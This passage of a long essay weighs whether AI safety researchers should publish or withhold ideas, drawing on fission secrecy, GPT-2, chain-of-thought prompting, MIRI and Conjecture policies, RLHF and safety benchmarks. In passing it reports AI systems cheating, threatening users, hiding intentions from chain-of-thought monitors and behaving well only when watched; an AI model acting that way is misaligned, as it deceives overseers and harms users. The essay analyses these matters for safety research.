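One objection to the principle of conformity is that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones. They also suggest counting the views of outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. But they concede that their principle would make things worse in a group whose members are already too reluctant to act alone, though they think modern science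 has little of that reluctance. If some alignment researchers have become afraid to publish anything, as their critics say, the principle gives them less reason to be more cautious.

### Between silence and publication

A researcher cannot take back a published idea, which favours steps that keep open the option of publishing later. But safety researchers who could have used the idea cannot recover the months they spend waiting for it.

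Asking one trusted person to read the idea first is an easy way to reduce errors. Suppose that each of the ten researchers consults a different reader, who also has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful idea, and publishes only if the reader agrees. Each researcher would then have a 1 per cent chance of publishing the harmful idea, and the chance that at least one of them did so would fall from 65 per cent to about 10 per cent. This check would also prevent some beneficial ideas from being published. A lone researcher who would otherwise publish a beneficial idea 90 per cent of the time would do so 81 per cent of the time.

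This works less well if the reader shares the researcher's assumptions, as a friend from the same small field may. The reader also needs to know enough about capability research to judge whether the idea is new, and many of the people who know most about it work for companies that could use the idea. Byrnes lists other difficulties with sharing in secret: he may not know the person well, the person may be planning to publish their own research, and he does not want to burden them with a secret.

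In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) describes a more formal review. A committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert would record who might misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, and what could reduce it. They would then decide how much to release and when to reconsider. They could publish everything, remove the dangerous details, share those details only with vetted outsiders, or delay release. Mira could answer the same questions in writing with the help of one reader.

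Removing dangerous details suits the evidence for a safety claim better than it suits a plan for building AGI. Navaie compares it to drug companies publishing their trial protocols and side-effect data without explaining how to make the drug. If Marigold is itself the method for building AGI, Mira would have little left to publish after removing it. Navaie also wants a public log of what researchers have withheld, so that others can challenge the decision. But a log entry for an idea about AGI might attract the attention that Mira was trying to avoid.

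Delaying release achieves less than it seems to. In Mira's second situation, publishing immediately would bring AGI forward by six months. If others are about six months behind her and she waits five months, publishing would bring it forward by only about one month, but safety researchers would lose five months of their head start. Delay is more useful if she first shares Marigold privately with a few safety researchers, who can work on it while everyone else waits. Setting a date to review the decision would keep a temporary delay from becoming permanent through neglect.

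Mira could instead publish the safety problem without the design. If Marigold would make an AI's plans unreadable to the people monitoring it, she could ask how to supervise a system whose plans people cannot read. Other researchers could work on that without hearing of Marigold, and their answers might apply to other designs. But a clear enough description of the problem could lead readers to the design.

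A LessWrong contributor faced this risk when preparing an essay on why an AI would have to act more independently to carry out ambitious tasks, since a persuasive explanation might have encouraged developers to build such systems. The contributor still thought it was probably best to speak plainly, because plenty of people in the industry could reach the same conclusion and a shared understanding would help safety researchers coordinate. Companies have since built AI agents on a large scale, so staying silent would not have kept the idea secret for long.

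Byrnes recommends making a separate plan for each plausible design. This method reveals the least. Marigold could be one of those designs without Mira revealing that she thinks it is the right one, and she could work on the plan for it herself.

The number of plans grows quickly with the number of open questions, though. Three independent yes-or-no questions about how AGI works give eight possible designs, and five give 32. Some safety work will apply to many of them, which reduces the total work. But if the plans for eight designs have nothing in common and researchers divide their time equally, seven-eighths of their work goes into designs that nobody builds. The more confident Mira is that Marigold is right, the more of that effort she could redirect by telling even a few researchers about it.

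## What has happened when AI research was kept private?

A researcher deciding whether to hold back an idea has to guess how long it would stay secret, and earlier attempts at secrecy offer some guidance. Physicists tried to withhold results on nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940. Since 2018, several AI organisations have kept research or models private because they feared what others would do with them.

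| What they withheld | Who withheld it | For how long | Who else found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons | Physicists in New York, 1939 | About a month | A team in Paris, at about the same time |
| How little graphite absorbs neutrons | Physicists in New York, 1940 | Throughout the war | A German physicist, who got the wrong answer |
| The full GPT-2 language model | OpenAI, 2019 | Nearly nine months | Two graduates, after six months |
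| Step-by-step prompting of language models | EleutherAI, a volunteer research group | Unclear | Players of a text game, who found it first, and later academics |
| New foundations for AI that people could align | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), from 2018 | No end date | Nobody, as far as outsiders know |

Only two of these secrets clearly lasted more than a year. One was a wartime measurement, and the other was research that MIRI itself lost hope in.

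### Nuclear fission

In January 1939 physicists around the world learned that a uranium nucleus can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that a bomb might be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei. He feared a German bomb, and on 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that they might have to keep such results out of print. In March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in separate teams at Columbia University, both found the neutrons and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

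Joliot-Curie's team had also found the neutrons, and published in *Nature* on 18 March. When the New York group proposed a wider agreement not to publish, the French replied that the idea was reasonable but too late, because a news service had already told the American press about related work. The Americans then published too. On 22 April the French team estimated that each split released 3.5 neutrons, which was too high but suggested that a chain reaction could work. Within a week, German physicists had alerted their government and officials had held a first meeting about uranium.

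The second attempt to keep fission research private went better. In 1940 Fermi found that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. Walther Bothe in Heidelberg later measured a much higher figure, probably because his graphite was impure, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much his measurement mattered, since cost also influenced the choice. The physicist Gregory Breit meanwhile persuaded American journals to send fission papers to a committee that could delay them. The journals recorded when each paper had arrived, so physicists could still claim their discoveries after the war. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

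AI research resembles early fission research in that separate teams often reach a result within weeks of one another, and one team that declines to join can defeat an agreement among the rest. A narrow technical result also seems easier to hide than the fact that something is possible. But few laboratories could study fission in 1939, most of the physicists feared the same enemy, and only a state could afford the factories for a bomb. AI research involves many thousands of people at competing companies, and anyone can rent the hardware for small experiments.

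Szilard's purpose was also different. He wanted secrecy so that his side would build the weapon first, and that could succeed without outsiders understanding the work. Secrecy about AGI is supposed to gain time for safety research, and many of the people who would do that research are outsiders.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text fluently, but released only its smallest version. The company worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August while it watched for misuse and let selected partners study the unreleased models, then published the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

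By then a copy of the full model was already public. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a copy in June but decided not to release it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released one they had made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, which had been public since August, so the last stage of the delay held back very little. The earlier stages gave people time to develop detectors. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on detection alone. Nobody can tell from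 the lack of observed misuse whether the delay prevented harm or the model was never very dangerous.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe weigh how much publishing research helps people who want to do harm against how much it helps people who want to prevent it. The balance depends on whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether each can understand and use it. It also depends on how many people will look for a remedy, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get the remedy to everyone who needs it.

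According to the framework, computer security researchers often favour disclosure because a program's maker can usually fix a reported flaw and send the fix to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that the same is true of AI. No update can stop people from believing convincing fake text, and a detector helps only where somebody has installed it.

The framework addresses deliberate misuse. Applying it to AGI means treating careless developers as the attackers and alignment researchers as the defenders. The developers mean no harm, but they are well funded and quick to use a new idea, so the assessment depends mostly on whether they would have found the idea anyway.

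### Chain-of-thought prompting

People often cite chain-of-thought prompting as an idea that a safety organisation kept secret. It means getting a language model to work through a problem in written steps before answering, which makes each step easier. In *NN Inner Monologue*, the writer Gwern explains why this helps with arithmetic, where one mistake spoils everything after it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete a five-step problem correctly 59 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent a step, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

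According to a story among alignment researchers, Conjecture, a London AI safety company, kept the idea private for a month or two while others found and published it. Leahy, who co-founded Conjecture and before it EleutherAI, says that EleutherAI discovered the technique, kept it secret and later published it, but he gave no dates. The published work may be EleutherAI's *Factored cognition*, which describes breaking arithmetic problems into parts so that GPT-3 could solve ones it otherwise could not.

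Leahy also believed that EleutherAI was ahead of everyone else in the world, but other people were already sharing the discovery on message boards while EleutherAI kept it secret. Gwern traces it to July 2020, when players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, found that a fictional character could solve sums if they talked it through the steps. GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick widely. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a bibliography on Gwern's site, lists anonymous forum posts from that year, followed by academic papers in 2021 and 2022.

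The academic record starts later. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI organisations, credits the discovery to papers from 2021 and 2022. Someone who searched only the scholarly literature in late 2020 would have concluded that the idea was new.

Staff at Conjecture argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that the idea took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, and that this "drastically slowed down progress" in AI. That overstates the time, since the first academic paper on the list came out about seven months after the players' discovery, and the paper that made the name famous came out after about eighteen. Rohin Shah asked why they thought the effect was drastic. Another commenter said the delay had almost no effect, because laboratories had discussed the idea internally many times and it caught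 on when models became good enough to use it. Gwern's observation that the trick seems to work only in very large models gives this view some support.

The Conjecture staff replied that publication also made the models more impressive, which brought in attention and money sooner, and that such effects compound. Shah objected that compounding does not increase the delay in the simplest model. If AI capability doubles every year and an idea raises it by 19 per cent, every later milestone comes three months sooner, because the field would have taken that long to improve by 19 per cent without the idea. The time gap stays at three months even as the capability gap grows. Extra investment could widen the time gap, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

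Chain of thought also turned out to be useful for safety. Models now write out much of their reasoning, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes this as a rare chance to see what an AI agent is planning. Successfully suppressing the technique would have delayed both more capable models and one of the main ways of monitoring them.

### Making secrecy the default

In *2018 update*, Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its discoveries internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

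He gave several reasons for the policy. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and few outsiders would have used them. Researchers had also been avoiding ideas they had not yet checked for danger. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. Under the policy, researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues before deciding whether it was too dangerous to make public.

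Soares also thought it was hard to predict where a theoretical insight would lead. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, makes computations more trustworthy but not faster, and he would want alignment insights of that kind to spread as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to discovering the methods that recognise cats in photographs, though it cannot do so itself. Because it may take years to learn which kind of insight someone has, he favoured long delays before publishing.

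He expected the policy to hurt recruitment, funding, feedback and collaboration, but predicted that it would make research significantly faster overall. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought it useful that someone had tried it, if only for data on the consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project sought a foundation for AI other than gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, but he lost hope partly because progress was slow. The feared funding shortage did not occur. Open Philanthropy alone gave MIRI $4.38 million that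 year.

Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since most ambitious research fails and nobody knows how the same project would have gone in public. But because of the secrecy, a researcher who wants to try something similar cannot read what MIRI tried or where it got stuck. MIRI's earlier caution is easier to judge. The institute reportedly spent almost six months deciding whether it was safe to publish logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. By Soares's own account, machine-learning researchers then made no use of it.

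Conjecture wrote more detailed rules and published them so that outsiders could hold it to them. Conjecture sorts projects into three levels:

| Level | Who may know | How it can become more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named people on a written list | Every member of the project and the company's coordinator must agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation | Every member must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve |
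| Public | Anyone | Nobody can make it secret again with confidence |

At Conjecture, any technical project that might conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. The rules also cover published techniques, because revealing that Conjecture uses one could draw attention to it. Members of a secret project can object to adding someone new, but the coordinator has the final word. Leahy was the first coordinator and had access to every project. Staff should share secrets aloud rather than in writing where possible. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior leader, loses their job, but honest mistakes are treated differently.

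The company justifies the short lists with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 21 per cent (0.95 to the 30th power). With five people it is 77 per cent. The company also groups secrets by project, because one boundary is easier to remember than a hundred.

Conjecture acknowledges that the rules have a drawback. It says that 99 per cent of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and that their entire value comes from sharing them. A need-to-know rule deprives colleagues of most of that value. Requiring everyone to agree before release will also suppress some good ideas.

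### What the leading laboratories publish now

The largest AI companies used to publish their research by default and now decide case by case. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

They still publish a good deal about safety. In 2026 Anthropic described its experiments with automated alignment researchers, cheating included, and OpenAI reported how much its own research relied on AI agents. The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects evidence on what stays inside:

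- **OpenAI.** Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work on extreme risks does come out. Steven Adler, who had left, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks.
- **Google DeepMind.** The *Financial Times* reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and former staff said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.
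- **Anthropic.** Two researchers said that it was generally willing to publish safety work even at a commercial cost, but that teams weighed the benefit against the effort.

Much of this evidence is anonymous or comes from one person, and Gao warned that he might not be typical. French-Owen was mostly describing practical safety work, such as preventing abuse, so he and Gao may both be right. The essay's own view is that ordinary causes, such as lack of time, probably explain most of what stays unpublished.

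Companies also withhold their models' reasoning. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains that the "thinking" ChatGPT shows its users is only a summary. Software developers who connect to such models receive the full reasoning, but it is encrypted, so they cannot read it. Outside researchers therefore lack the main evidence for judging whether a model's written reasoning is honest.

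Disclosure can let outsiders assess an AI company's mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised Anthropic for mistakes that let training put pressure on what models wrote in their reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions, and later models may inherit the habit if they learn from its output. Redwood added that the mistakes were not typical of Anthropic's safety work, because its risk report did not rely heavily on reading models' reasoning. The outside researchers could make both points only because they knew what had happened.

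### Safety secrecy and commercial secrecy

Outsiders can't tell whether a company is hiding a training method to slow down reckless rivals or to keep its customers. In either case, the company restricts access, asks staff to sign confidentiality agreements and leaves competitors to find the method for themselves. A company may sincerely have both motives, as OpenAI said it did with GPT-4.

A company's motive for keeping research private affects whether it shares safety techniques. A company worried about catastrophe should want its rivals to have any method that makes models safer without making them much more capable. A company worried about market share may prefer to be the only one with a trustworthy product, or to have a head start when regulation tightens. It might even conceal a technique it finds too expensive, to avoid criticism for not using it. *On closed-door AI safety research*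 calls such withholding "safety hoarding" and presents much of its account as speculation. Its best evidence comes from self-driving cars, where a 2025 study found that people in the industry regarded crash data as a competitive advantage.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and a project's goals was probably good in both the short and the long run. He found openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities harder to judge. It spreads the benefits of AI and makes it less likely that one group will hold all the power, but it also narrows the gap between competitors. A developer with a lead of only two weeks can't spend six months on a safety measure without falling behind, as one with a long lead could.

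Commercial secrecy therefore accidentally does some of what Bostrom wanted when it keeps powerful methods from spreading, but it does harm when it also covers safety methods. It also keeps secrets from the wrong people. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally" among laboratories, many of which are close neighbours, so a nearby rival may hear of a new method before a university researcher in another country does.

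### The argument against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo once thought that openness about AGI would be bad, because it would intensify the race and favour whoever cut corners. He explains in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* why he changed his mind.

In 2025 he guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. While it was secret, they would use it to build more capable systems. Perhaps a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether those systems were aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, since any of them could leak.

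Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that this small group believes is aligned. If the group were right, it would secretly control the most powerful technology in the world. Even well-meaning people might then abuse it, for instance to avoid being tried for risks they had taken earlier.

He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless of what anyone announces, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. Keeping such work secret mainly excludes the people who could have objected to it. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

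As a remedy, he proposes that companies keep the model's weights secret but report their best internal results on capability tests, publish their safety case, and let employees criticise it in public. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. He estimates that this would bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for misalignment.

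Leahy, however, believes that 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment OpenAI published its paper, because the damage came from the news that such a model was possible. If he is right, a public leaderboard of internal results would speed up rivals even if the weights were kept private. Kokotajlo's answer assumes that rivals are already going at full speed. That may be true of the leading companies, but it is less clearly true of governments that have not yet decided how much to spend.

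A commenter on his essay doubted that publicity would spread power at all, because whoever chooses the AI's goals has the power, and informing the public does not give it a say in that choice. The commenter expected that if developers tried to set up a democratic process for choosing the goals, either the American government would take control and subvert it, or it would work so badly that its results were almost random. This is a fair criticism of transparency as a complete solution. It is weaker against the scientific half of the argument, since outside researchers can find a fault in a model without having any say over its goals.

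The gap between private and public models matters more now that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models. When a company holds a model back, only insiders and invited testers can study it. Kokotajlo's proposal would let a company delay selling a model without delaying research on it.

### Giving outsiders enough to work with

Independent safety researchers complain that they have to guess what AI companies already know. They may spend a year on a problem that a company solved privately, or avoid an obvious problem because they assume a company is working on it. They also study weaker models than the ones that worry them.

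One proposed remedy is a shared private research space. Independent researchers would sign agreements not to disclose, compete or publish freely, in return for access to the private research of one laboratory or a group of laboratories. They would receive no salary and report to nobody. A group of laboratories could also agree on common rules for handling dangerous ideas. Conjecture hoped other laboratories would do this when it published its policy.

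Few people may want to join. Academics need to publish, and few other researchers remain. Someone who had earlier made a similar proposal admitted that it did not seem to solve a problem for anyone he had contacted. Supporters reply that the field as a whole has the problem, so asking individuals about their own work would not reveal it.

The risk of leaks would also limit the size of a private research group. Conjecture calculates that a group of 100 people, each 99 per cent reliable, would have only a 37 per cent chance of keeping a secret. The ten thousand researchers in Kokotajlo's proposal could not keep one, and the proposal works only because they would test models without seeing how the company had made them. Wide access is therefore suitable for finding bad behaviour, but research that requires knowledge of the training methods is better done by a small private group.

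In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. From what is public, the agreement does not appear to cover techniques for dealing with them. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* noted that some industry bodies are powerful and others are just publicity, and that the Forum's existence does not show which kind it is.

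The essay suggests that auditors bound by confidentiality should have full access to a company's safety research and certify whether it shares what others need. Amodei wants evaluators inside every leading company to check its promises, and they might do this too. They could tell the public that a company was withholding an important safety method without revealing the method. But there would be few of them, and they would spend their time judging the company's work, so an independent researcher who needed the method would still have to wait for the company to release it.

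## Can preparing for success make the outcome worse?

The case for starting early assumes that the work does less harm than good. Publishing a design for AGI would be obviously harmful, but safety work that nobody needs to keep secret might also do harm. Such work could postpone an accident until AI is powerful enough to make it much worse. It could make AI systems more capable or easier to sell. It could also persuade voters and governments that they don't need to stop anything. A project may carry one of these risks without the others, and different evidence bears on each.

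### The climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures can be dangerous if AI is certain to fail sooner or later. Their main example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks an onlooker for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling, so a fall that would have broken a few bones may now kill her, and an onlooker who cares about her should refuse.

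The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher if people provide the safety measure than if they don't.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

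Only the first premise requires certainty. The second and third are about expectations, so the argument allows for a powerful system that happens to fail harmlessly. If all four premises are true, people should not provide the safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. The argument doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time, or against halting AI development, because that would stop the danger from growing.

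Whether preparing for success makes the outcome worse depends heavily on how certain failure is. Suppose AI fails early and kills 100,000 people without a safety measure, but fails later and kills 1 million with it.

| What happens | Expected deaths without the measure | Expected deaths with it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is certain, and people stop developing AI after the first one | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
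| The same, except that the measure has a 95 per cent chance of preventing failure for good | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Failure is certain, and development continues after the first one | 1,100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The top row is the climb argument. In the middle row, failure is no longer certain and the result reverses. But the measure needs a better than 90 per cent chance of preventing the late failure in this example, and about a 99.999 per cent chance if that failure would kill all 8 billion people.

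The bottom row does not depend on such optimism. A company whose system causes a disaster may repair the fault and carry on, and the late failure would then happen as well as the early one.

Real cases lie somewhere between these rows. Let q be the chance that the measure prevents the late failure, and c the chance that an early failure would make people stop for good. The measure then reduces expected deaths if:

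q > c − (early deaths ÷ late deaths)

When the late failure could kill everyone, the last term is close to zero. The safety measure then helps only if it is more likely to prevent the catastrophe than an earlier accident is to make people stop.

### Optimism, Mitigation and Holism

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three groups. One group, the optimists, denies that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that making disasters less frequent only postpones the next one, which makes it worse, so safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. They see three obstacles to this. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices (bottlenecking). Near-perfect safety also requires ever finer control, while doing damage requires hardly any (the perfection barrier). And if AI increases safety and danger equally, the balance between them will still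 fluctuate, so danger will sometimes exceed safety (equilibrium fluctuation).

These obstacles make failure more likely but not certain. Suppose the chance of a failure is 10 per cent in the first decade. If it stays at 10 per cent every decade, the chance of getting through a century without one is 35 per cent, and failure becomes practically certain in the long run. If it halves every decade, the chance of never having one is about 81 per cent. Optimists therefore need the risk to keep falling, but they don't need perfect safety at any particular time. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the risk will keep falling, and nobody can yet measure whether it is.

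Mitigation means accepting that AI will fail and trying to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same obstacles apply and that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it. Mitigation may also make the date of failure less predictable, which can increase the expected harm. If harm grows with the square of the time until failure, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm. A failure equally likely in year 2 or year 8 does 34 on average ((4 + 64) ÷ 2), although the average date is the same.

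They concede that some measures can both prevent a fall and soften one. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climb easier, and the climber could grab them on the way down, so she might be better off with them even if she fell from higher up. Much practical preparation is more like handles than chalk. A hospital that can work without its computers will lose fewer patients in an AI-driven cyberattack, whenever the attack comes.

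Holists object that the argument covers only the first failure. One version of the objection is that people learn more from a serious failure than from a trivial one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. Another version is that the benefits of AI may outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this claim too speculative to rely on.

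Cappelen and colleagues give more attention to the version in which catastrophe is inevitable. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger. They agree that saving the village is still plainly right, but say AI is different because nobody can be sure of a final catastrophe, since a superintelligence might ignore people.

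That answer weakens their argument. They are certain of a failure that kills 10,000 people and uncertain about one that kills everyone, which is consistent. But if the final catastrophe is avoidable, safety work might prevent it, and the argument then depends on how likely that is. The bottlenecks and fluctuations are reasons for pessimism, but they don't show that an accident would be any more effective at making people stop.

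### Did RLHF speed up AI?

The climb argument also depends on the assumption that safety measures let AI become more powerful before it fails. This could happen through capability spillover, in which work meant to improve safety also makes AI more capable. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind they preferred. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 as a first step towards aligning more capable systems. It later helped turn a language model into ChatGPT.

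In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) still defends RLHF research. He thinks researchers can study hard alignment problems productively only after they have a basic solution and can see where it fails. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also use many of the same techniques. He doubts that the work did much harm, because simpler training methods were nearly as good and others would have developed RLHF once it became profitable. He argues that holding it back would have hidden how capable the models already were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. He sees keeping AI less useful to delay it as like opposing a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

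In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could use it and few people had noticed how much the models had improved.

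They came closer to agreeing once they compared figures. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano then estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI. He also worried about Google and Microsoft joining the race, which he thought would make AI harder to regulate.

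Both estimates cover ChatGPT as a whole, so the effect of RLHF alone should be smaller. Even by Habryka's figures, RLHF was worth developing if it shortened the remaining safety work by more than about four months. Christiano's argument implies that it did, but one participant in the discussion conceded that the follow-up methods needed models about a hundred times larger than expected. Safety researchers therefore gained less from having RLHF early than its developers had hoped. If Soares is right that nobody can shorten the longest steps in alignment, saving time on the other steps does not make up for the lost weeks.

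Habryka's case grew stronger in early 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that threatened and insulted some users. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the best alternative to RLHF and that the result was not commercially viable. His evidence about the training was another writer's guess.

Christiano wants researchers to explain which important failure their work addresses, such as a model giving a wrong answer despite having learned the right one. He doesn't treat every improvement to RLHF as alignment research.

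### What safety benchmarks measure

Beyond the single case of RLHF, a broader approach is to ask whether scores on safety tests simply rise as models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which came to about 71 per cent. They then measured how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking, with 100 per cent meaning identical orders.

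Scores on two common tests of how well models satisfy human preferences had correlations of 79 and 62 per cent with general capability. The average correlation among the capability tests themselves was 68 per cent, so by this measure the two alignment tests looked like further tests of capability. A company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They found it hard to predict which safety tests would be independent of capability, and they recommend that anyone who designs a new one report its correlation with capability.

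The high correlations show that more capable models do better on these tests, but not that alignment research makes models more capable, which is what spillover means. In one test, people voted for the better of two answers, and in the other, an AI system graded conversations. Neither test would reveal a model that behaves well only when watched.

Studies of more dangerous behaviour have found a much weaker connection. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and capability. It measured capability by models' rankings on LMArena, a voting site that Ren and colleagues had counted, under the site's earlier name, as a test of alignment. Some of the disagreement about spillover therefore comes from different definitions of alignment.

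*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, found that the correlation between capability and the misalignment score depends on which models researchers include. It was −0.45 among 21 models, but 0.07 among 19 newer ones. Among models from the same company, it was positive for some companies and negative for others, and close to zero on average. In one test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, half of the 22 models refused every request, so the test could not rank those models against each other.

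A low correlation with capability does not prove that a test measures safety well. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that capability tests with the same label tend to rank models alike, while safety tests with the same label often do not. For refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, some pairs of tests ranked models in unrelated or even opposite orders. The tests may be measuring different parts of a complicated concept. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a similar result for nine tests chosen because they seemed independent of capability. Apart from three jailbreak tests, many of them were only weakly related to one another.

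None of these studies measures spillover directly. To do that, researchers would have to train one copy of a model with a safety method and another without it, then compare what each could do. That comparison would still miss the effect Habryka cared about most, because a method can make a model much more attractive to customers and investors without making it more intelligent.

### Does alignment clear the way for superintelligence?

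In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that alignment research makes it much easier to develop superintelligence as a product. Aligned systems behave in ways that customers, governments and the media accept, so companies can sell them and use the income to build more powerful ones.

Nielsen thinks alignment would not remove the main danger of superintelligence, which is the power it gives to whoever uses it. He worries about what he calls recipes for ruin, cheap technologies that could kill most of humanity. An engineered virus might be one. A superintelligence that understood biology well enough to cure diseases could also design such a virus, whether or not it remained under human control.

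Even if one company aligns its own product, armies, criminals and rival companies can learn its techniques and adapt them to make a system serve other purposes, or remove the system's safeguards. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies need it for their products and will pay for it. They have much less reason to fund efforts to stop the spread of dangerous technologies. He believes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similar more likely, though he says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

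He does not recommend building misaligned AI. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. She probably needs it to reach the Olympics, but training only her arms will eventually slow her down. The goal is to make the world safe, and control over AI systems is one contribution to it.

OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause in general releases support the commercial part of his argument. In both cases a safety problem kept a model off the market, so a better safety method would have let the company release it sooner. In early 2023 Christiano could argue that RLHF made little difference to the companies' income, but that argument is harder to make about safety methods now.

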